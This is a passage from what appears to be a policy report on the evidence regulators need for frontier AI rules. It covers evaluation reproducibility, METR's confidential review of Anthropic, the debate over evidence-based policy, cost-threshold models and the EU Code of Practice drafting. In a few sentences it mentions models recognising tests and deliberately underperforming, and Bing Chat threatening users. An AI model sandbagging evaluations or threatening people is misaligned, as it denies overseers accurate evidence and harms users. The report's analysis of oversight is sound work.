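All the studies of rule texts also start from the published proposal. If a company has already persuaded the agency by then, its comment will ask for no changes, so its influence will not show up. Holm and Goodwin note that researchers have documented extensive influence by organised groups both before and during the comment period. The studies can also overstate a company's influence, because an agency may make a change the company asked for but for its own reasons.

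None of these studies was about frontier AI, but they suggest that a developer is more likely to influence an agency if it provides specific data the agency can check, and that a long, respectful reply does not necessarily mean the agency agrees.

### What makes a test result usable

Much of the most important evidence about frontier models consists of test results that never enter a docket. Developers publish these results when they release a model or share them privately with bodies such as CAISI. Governments have begun to agree on what such results should contain.

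The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. They met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations, in which software runs the test and scores the answers. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and links it to CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

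AI safety institutes agreed on principles about the objective, reproducibility and transparency of evaluations, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They did not settle how to evaluate whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, or what information evaluators should share. A regulator can use the principles as a checklist, but they do not include a specific test or threshold.

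The five developers' hypothetical cyber test illustrates the checklist. The test sets a limit of 20 successful break-ins in 100 attempts on a simulated network. Suppose a developer reports 15.

The regulator needs to know why the developer ran the test. A score of 15 might serve as an early warning that a model needs closer study, or as grounds for releasing it. An early-warning test can be cheap and crude, because a false alarm leads only to more testing. A test that clears a model for release has to be much harder to pass by accident. If the developer states the test's purpose only after seeing the score, it can choose a purpose that suits the result.

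#### Whether someone else would get the same score

To repeat the test, an outside evaluator needs the exact model version, its tools, the prompts, the scoring rules, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Even a perfect repeat might produce a different score. With only 100 attempts, a score of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 9% to 23%, so the true rate could be above the limit. A developer should report that range along with the score.

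Few published results come with this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. Details were missing most often where developers had reported their own results. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The collection includes benchmarks of every kind, so tests of dangerous capabilities may be better or worse documented than this. Still, these findings give regulators good reason to distrust a single score that has not been repeated.

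#### Whether the evaluator tried hard enough

An honest evaluator can still underestimate a model. The model might refuse to attack a network because its safeguards were on, or fail because it lacked suitable tools. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's real capabilities "elicitation."

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt at a very hard target has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

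1 − 0.98ⁿ

That gives an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts will probably report that the model cannot do the task, even though an attacker who tries a hundred times will probably succeed.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one reason a reassuring result may be invalid. Since a low score lets the developer release its model, the regulator should ask what the evaluator did to raise the score. The answer should cover the tools, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were off, and the best result anyone obtained.

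#### What the score means for harm

Even if a score is reproducible and the testers elicited the model's abilities well, it measures performance on a simulated network. Real networks have defenders who may notice an intruder, and real attackers can combine the model with their own skill. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the frequent failure of test results to predict real-world performance. A score can be too high or too low, so a developer cannot assume that it overstates the danger.

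To connect the score to harm, the developer would have to explain how success in the simulation relates to success against real targets, who would use the model this way, and how much damage they could do. Some of this evidence has to come from outside AI, such as insurers' records of cyberattacks or trials with human attackers. Where nobody has such evidence, the score can still show whether one model is more capable than the last, if both took the same test, but not whether 20 successes is an acceptable number.

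### Evidence that developers keep confidential

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about a test. The questions in a biological evaluation could help someone build a weapon, and a published test may end up in the training data of the next model. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers for handling such evidence at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

| Who can see the evidence | What it can support |
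|---|---|
| Anyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Approved reviewers in confidence, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Nobody outside the developer | Background only, and never a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

The last tier is the most useful one for a regulator to copy. It lets a developer keep evidence secret, but the developer then can't rely on that evidence. Unlike a conference, a regulator may also be able to demand the evidence by law and review it in confidence.

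#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most ambitious recent attempt at confidential review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since faster progress leaves less time to notice new dangers. Its staff worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

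METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the estimate rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

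METR gave some kinds of evidence more weight than others. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement.

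Outsiders can follow only part of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

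Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator that is bound to keep it secret.

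#### How a public summary can mislead

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a regulator can miss by reading only the public version. In that version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

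METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it did not show how close the company was to the threshold. When a company reports only which side of a threshold it is on, a regulator should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

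#### How far to trust a confidential reviewer

METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, which is a reason to take its agreement seriously. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic relied on had problems with sample size and question framing. In an October 2025 review, METR had judged the company's redactions justified on balance.

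The terms of access matter as much as the reviewer's record. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. But even an unused veto is a problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether other reviews went unpublished. A regulator that wants to rely on such work should insist that the evaluator can always report to the regulator, whatever the company lets the public see.

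Regulators also risk mistaking one judgement repeated by several sources for agreement. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If a developer, a news report and an adviser to a regulator all draw on the same METR estimate, the regulator still has only one piece of evidence. The best remedy is for a second team to analyse the same confidential data without seeing METR's conclusions.

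A US agency that bases a binding rule on confidential results also risks having a court strike the rule down. A court struck down the federal rule on window blinds partly because the agency had withheld incident data from the people invited to comment. An agency can more safely use confidential evidence to decide which companies to investigate or which records to demand. To then write a limit into a rule, it will need evidence it can show to the companies and the public, which may mean running a new test whose results it can publish.

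## How much proof to require before acting

An agency may have evidence it can publish and still not know whether a risk is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A regulator that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so its account of the technology is already a year old.

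The evidence is also much better for some risks than for others. Harms from AI-generated media are well documented, but researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers that may come with future capabilities. A regulator that always insisted on observed harm would act on those dangers only after the harm had occurred, however severe it might be.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

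In September 2024, while California was deciding whether to enact a frontier AI safety bill called SB 1047, seventeen academics published a short statement on how evidence should guide AI policy. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of how to reduce them.
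2. That understanding is still quite limited.
3. A major law passed without it may do more harm than good.
4. Therefore, before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard.

They wanted researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable and that much of it is missing. But they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, so a regulator that relies on it will keep neglecting the same risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster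 produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

Their second argument is that industries called for more research to delay regulation in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Some people suspected that calls for more evidence in AI policy had the same purpose. The newsletter Transformer observed in November 2024 that many of those calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic.

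Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen academics had company ties that the statement did not disclose. The statement later gained a general note about unlisted affiliations, and a 2025 follow-up by much of the same group listed company roles. Such ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not make it wrong.

The tobacco case supports a narrower conclusion than Casper and colleagues suggest. Researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer by the 1950s, and the companies' own studies confirmed it. The case shows that an industry can keep demanding proof after it exists, not that governments should act without proof. The examples are also all dangers that turned out to be real, whereas a fair test of early action would include feared dangers that never materialized.

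#### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge.

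Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, a way to report harms after release and perhaps a registry of capable models. In a July 2025 Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani said policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Both sides therefore support rules that generate evidence, and both would ask for more proof before a ban.

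The 2024 statement said there was no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in existing policies, and called for more rigorous studies of which models to cover and how much developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues would use an imperfect threshold now, without waiting for those studies, arguing that a registration rule would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. That argument is persuasive for registration. But their fifteen process goals also include independent risk assessments, which cost developers much more, so a process rule can still be expensive.

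A regulator could also wait for scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines this as general agreement among experts, built on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. Bommasani found no established process for reaching it on AI policy and recommended the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. The climate panel works by reasoned agreement instead of voting, and uses fixed terms for degrees of likelihood where its experts remain uncertain. It has produced only six assessment reports in 37 years. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, but even a faster version of the climate process would struggle to keep up with new models.

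### What the California Report recommended

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three senior academics what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published the following June. Several signatories of the 2024 statement worked on the report, which cites Casper and colleagues in support of policies that generate evidence.

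The report accepts many kinds of evidence. Medicine often gives priority to randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is too immature for that. A regulator may therefore also use comparisons with past technologies, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a system fail. The report points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

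| Historical case | What happened | Lesson for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Internet security | In 1988 the Morris worm compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day; the underlying weaknesses persisted | Early design choices are hard to reverse |
| Tobacco | Companies cast doubt on research that their own studies confirmed | Require disclosure, and check it |
| Fossil fuels | ExxonMobil's internal models predicted warming fairly well while its public statements stressed uncertainty | Let outsiders examine companies' forecasts |
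| Seat belts | The US required them in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern type | A safety rule need not make a product less useful |

The report also praises building codes, which keep changing as engineering improves, and US pesticide rules, which allow conditional approvals and emergency exemptions. A regulator can use these cases to think about how rules go wrong, but not to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

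#### Transparency and incident reporting

The report mainly recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more and outsiders can check what they publish. In a 2024 index that the report cites, major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release. The report also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service by testing its model for flaws.

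For harms that appear after release, the California Report recommends a government reporting system. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report voluntarily. The list of reportable events should start narrow, so that serious reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and grow as officials learn what they are missing. Incidents often go unreported in such systems, so US aviation encourages people to report by keeping reports confidential.

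#### What the public feedback changed

The working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters objected that AI companies had been far more open about risk than tobacco companies ever were. Others disagreed about compute thresholds or asked for a precise definition of an incident.

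In the final version, the authors:

- strengthened their warning against relying on training compute alone;
- put more emphasis on a narrow initial definition of reportable incidents;
- discussed whistleblower protection for people who are not employees; and
- acknowledged that compulsory disclosure could raise free-speech problems under the US Constitution.

They kept the tobacco and energy cases but said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They attributed the revisions to further review and the pace of change as well as to the feedback, so the submissions may not have prompted all of them.

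The evidence changed between the two versions. In February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### Weighing a needless rule against a late one

A simple model shows why some rules need more proof than others. Let p be the probability that a risk is real, and C the cost of the rule if it is not. Let H be the net loss from failing to act on a real risk, which is the harm the rule would have prevented minus the cost of the rule.

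A regulator that acts has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and one that does not act has an expected loss of p × H. Acting is better when:

p > C / (C + H)

The table applies this to two rules, with invented numbers. The first requires developers to report serious cyber incidents. The second bans the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test.

| | Reporting duty | Release ban |
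|---|---|---|
| Cost if the risk is not real (C) | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Harm prevented if the risk is real | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Net loss from not acting (H) | $990 million | $30 billion |
| Act if the probability exceeds | 1% | 40% |

If the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real, it should require the reports but not impose the ban. This difference supports both the high standard of proof that Bommasani and colleagues want for highly committal policy and the willingness of Casper and colleagues to adopt process rules early when they impose little burden.

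For comparison with climate policy, the British government's Stern Review, which the California Report cites, estimated that reducing emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year and that not reducing them would cost 5% to 20%. If the spending prevented the whole loss, it would be worthwhile when the probability of that loss was above 20% on the lower estimate, or 5% on the higher one. This is only a rough illustration, because the Stern figures already account for some uncertainty and no policy would prevent all the damage.

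The regulator also has to ask whether the rule would work. If the incident reports prevented only $100 million of harm, the threshold for requiring them would rise from 1% to 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world, so doubt about whether a rule would work can matter as much as doubt about the danger. Reporting can also be expensive. The California Report cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle compulsory cyber-incident reports, though it expects the benefits to be far larger.

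### When another study is worth the delay

A study can help the regulator only if some possible result would change its decision. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is real. For the reporting duty, a reassuring result would lower the probability that the risk is real from 10% to about 3%. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the regulator would require the reports whatever the study found, and it has no reason to wait for the study.

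The release ban is different. Suppose the regulator now thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is real, which is enough to justify the ban. If it acts at once, its expected loss is half of $20 billion, or $10 billion. If it waits and follows the study, there is a 10% chance that it misses a real risk and a 10% chance that it imposes a needless ban. Its expected loss is:

(0.1 × $30 billion) + (0.1 × $20 billion) = $5 billion

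The study therefore saves $5 billion, before counting any harm that occurs while the regulator waits. That harm adds to the loss only if the risk is real and the study detects it, and the chance of both is 40%. If the study takes three months and a real risk would cause $2 billion of damage a month, waiting adds 0.4 × $6 billion, or $2.4 billion. This is less than the study saves, so waiting is still the better choice. At $5 billion a month, waiting adds $6 billion, which brings the total expected loss from waiting to $11 billion. The added harm is now more than the study saves, so the regulator should act now.

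A regulator that decides to wait for more evidence should name the study it is waiting for, the date it expects the result and the finding that would change its mind. If it can't, it is probably just postponing the decision.

More research may also not solve the main problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers agree still needs study, cautions that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing risk. Its contributors worry that some incidents will continue even though established technical practices could prevent them.

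### Objections to the calculation

People disagree about H, and anyone who sets it high enough can justify almost any rule. If H is a thousand times C, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and someone who fears human extinction would choose a far larger multiple. A regulator can limit this problem by counting only the harm that the rule itself would prevent. It should also count the benefits a ban would delay, such as new medicines, because C can be very large too.

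**The probabilities are uncertain.** Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. This objection applies much more strongly to a precise forecast than to the threshold. A regulator can impose the reporting duty without choosing between an expert who says 5% and one who says 60%, since both are above 1%. But whether the ban is justified depends on which expert is right, so the regulator needs better evidence or a less burdensome rule.

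**Some rules are hard to undo.** A licensing system creates officials, consultants and licensed companies with an interest in keeping it, so a mistake does more harm than its first year shows. An expiry date or a compulsory review can reduce that harm. But the effects of inaction can also be irreversible. The internet's early security flaws became part of widely used systems, and developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them openly.

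The calculation also adds losses that fall on different people. A developer bears most of the loss from a delayed release, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used its model. A regulator may reasonably give more weight to harm to people who had no say in taking the risk.

### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether a developer may release a model. The developer may release it if the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, but has to wait if it must prove the model safe itself.

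*Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for preventing human extinction from AI, puts the burden of proof on developers. Companies building systems above a certain compute threshold would have to show "affirmative evidence of safety", and governments would prohibit systems above a higher limit. The investor Martin Casado, quoted by Casper and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI.

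A strict duty to prove safety could amount to a ban, because testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but cannot try every prompt and tool to show that it is not. The duty could then need the stronger evidence required to justify a ban. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, a developer benefits from not looking for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

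A better arrangement separates the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Developers have the models and the test results, so they should always have to run the tests and hand over the findings. What those findings must show, and how convincingly, can then depend on the consequences of a mistake. A developer should have to show why a cheap safeguard against severe harm is unnecessary, while a regulator who wants a long ban should have to show why nothing milder would work.

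Some developers have already taken precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But these developers could still release their models, so their example is less useful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof when the remedy is a ban.

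### Rules that apply only after a test result

A regulator can also decide now what it will do if a test later shows a particular capability. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues called for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be able to run a large cyberattack might still agree on what to do if it can.

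Developers already make such if-then commitments in their safety frameworks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes evaluations under these commitments as tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is easier to evaluate than risk, which is another practical reason to base the condition on capability.

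A conditional ban costs much less than an immediate one if the capability never appears, since developers pay only for the testing. But the test has to be accurate enough to justify the response it triggers. In the invented release ban example, the risk starts with a 10% chance of being real, and the ban is justified only if that probability reaches 40%. A positive result from a test that is right 80% of the time raises it to about 31%, which is too low. A positive result from a test that is right 90% of the time raises it to 50%, which is enough. A less accurate test could still trigger a cheaper response, such as a second evaluation by an outside team.

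False negatives are harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would never trigger the rule. The regulator should therefore also be able to act on other evidence, such as a real incident, and should require testers to repeat the evaluation when a developer gives a model new tools.

An if-then plan also needs someone ready to act when its condition is met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that governments should decide well in advance who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. It also argues that they should be able to verify and enforce developers' own commitments. Otherwise a developer can drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

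Writing the whole condition into a statute would create a different problem. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommended that any legal duty to have such a policy stay fairly abstract for now, because the risks were changing and poorly understood, work on thresholds had barely begun, dangerous-capability tests had no best practices, and experts disagreed about which safeguards would be adequate. Developers and governments have since done more work on all four, but thresholds remain disputed. A legislature can require developers to test for named dangers and hold back a model that fails, while leaving the test method and pass mark to a document that officials can revise more quickly.

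## Drafting a standard with industry: the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. It leaves the detail to a Code of Practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risks, and those developers took part in the drafting. The drafts and some of the lobbying papers are public, so anyone can compare what companies and civil society groups asked for with what they got.

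### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process in July 2024. About 1,000 stakeholders took part at first, and the European Commission later put the total at more than 1,400, including companies, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and member states. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the text. They ran four working groups and drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

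Some of the workshops were only for companies that build models. Industry had asked for special treatment before the workshops began. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, recommended that the AI Office keep developers' input clearly separate from everyone else's, because so few companies build such models. It also warned that developers might ignore an unattractive code and rely on their own ways of complying.

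| Draft | Published | Deadline for written comments | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Added examples of performance indicators |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Dropped the indicators; 16 safety and security commitments |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | None | No further public draft before publication |

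Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the drafters received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The drafters published the second draft five weeks after the first. A large company can assign a team to keep up with such a timetable, but many campaign groups had only one or two people following the whole process. The final text then took more than three months, and the public saw no new draft in that time.

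### What each side asked for and what it got

#### Tests by outside evaluators

The hardest question was whether developers must let outsiders test a model before release. The second draft would have required developers to give external evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access to the model and enough time, engineering support and computing power. A company paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict conditions.

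A follow-up paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. Both papers are unsigned, but Microsoft probably filed them. The record listing them in Germany's official register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, 2025) has the same timestamp as a version of Microsoft's entry there (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

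The follow-up paper pointed out that a recital of the Act allows either internal or external testing. It also argued that qualified assessors were scarce and that nobody had established how to tell whether an external test was valid. The Code should therefore only encourage outside assessment, and only when:

- the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones;
- the developer lacked the expertise to assess them; and
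- the developer could find a qualified assessor.

Another unsigned company paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, added that compulsory assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued the opposite. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They noted that EU law already requires independent checks on products such as medical devices and machines, and annual checks on the largest online platforms. They also cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that companies cannot check themselves. But outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years, so those two scandals are better evidence that outside checks can also fail.

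Neither side offered much quantitative evidence. The companies did not count the available assessors, and Soder and Oueslati did not show how often outsiders had found dangers that developers' tests missed.

The final text makes outside evaluation the default. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exemptions, one for a model already shown to be comparably safe and one for a developer that cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Civil society got the default it wanted, but the exemptions resemble two of the three conditions in the company paper. A developer's own expertise does not exempt it from outside evaluation. The rule's effect now depends heavily on how readily the AI Office accepts claims that a new model is comparably safe.

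#### The list of systemic risks

The second draft required developers to identify and reduce systemic risks, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, but let them choose whether to act on "additional risks". Large-scale illegal discrimination was listed as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make addressing it optional, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the campaign group LobbyControl.

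The third draft required developers to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that checks on risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) quotes parliamentarians calling the change "dangerous, undemocratic".

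Companies had less success on the risk of harmful manipulation. *Key Considerations* asked the drafters to make this risk optional too, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how someone builds a model into a product and is therefore hard to measure in the model alone. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text keeps it as one of four risks that need particular attention, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and cyber offence. Only two of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared listed manipulation, so the drafters went well beyond industry practice.

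The argument about measuring risks in the model applies to discrimination as well as manipulation, since both harms depend heavily on use. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied to the argument in general terms, saying that regulators set safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle built around it. The drafters accepted the companies' request on discrimination but refused the one on manipulation, so the technical argument alone cannot explain both decisions.

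Risks to fundamental rights remained in the final Code. ALLAI lists them among the broader types of systemic risk in the text, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that parliamentarians had secured important provisions on them.

#### Security

*Key opportunities* called the second draft's rules for protecting model weights too prescriptive. It asked for security goals instead, and for references to existing standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53. These are general information security standards, and the paper did not show that they would stop a determined attacker from stealing model weights. Corporate Europe Observatory's long account of the lobbying does not discuss the security of model weights.

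The final chapter moved towards the companies' approach. Each signatory states which attackers its security must withstand, including insiders, and may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective. But under a general principle in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The standard therefore rises whenever practice improves, and the leading companies have some control over it because they largely determine the state of the art.

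#### Reporting

Companies complained most consistently about paperwork. One performance indicator in the second draft would have committed developers to spending a fixed percentage of engineering hours on assessing risk. *Key opportunities* argued that this would discourage automation. The objection was sound, because a company that automated a slow test would have appeared to be doing less for safety. The drafters dropped all performance indicators from the third draft and made the reporting commitments more precise, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

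Twelve European digital associations still considered the reporting too heavy, calling the third draft "encouraging" but "insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *Key Considerations* asked the drafters to remove requirements for reports on near-misses and for an assessment due four weeks after a developer first notified the AI Office of a model. It said that in most cases training would not have finished by then. A regulator can use this kind of comment because it identifies a specific conflict between the rule and the way companies work.

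Under the final text, signatories keep reports on serious incidents for at least five years and wider safety records for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies had asked to end six-monthly reports, but the drafters kept a six-monthly update for each signatory's most capable models, with exceptions.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to reduce risk, and not for models that qualify as similarly safe. A group of parliamentarians complained that the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute.

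### Who had access to the drafters

Nobody disputes that developers had their own workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory found that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list. Other participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. They had to submit questions through an online tool, where the group voted for their favourites. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but people inside the process said it never did. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

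Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, as nearly 400 organisations took part. But the number of participants is a poor measure of influence, because a single organisation can say very little in a crowded online meeting.

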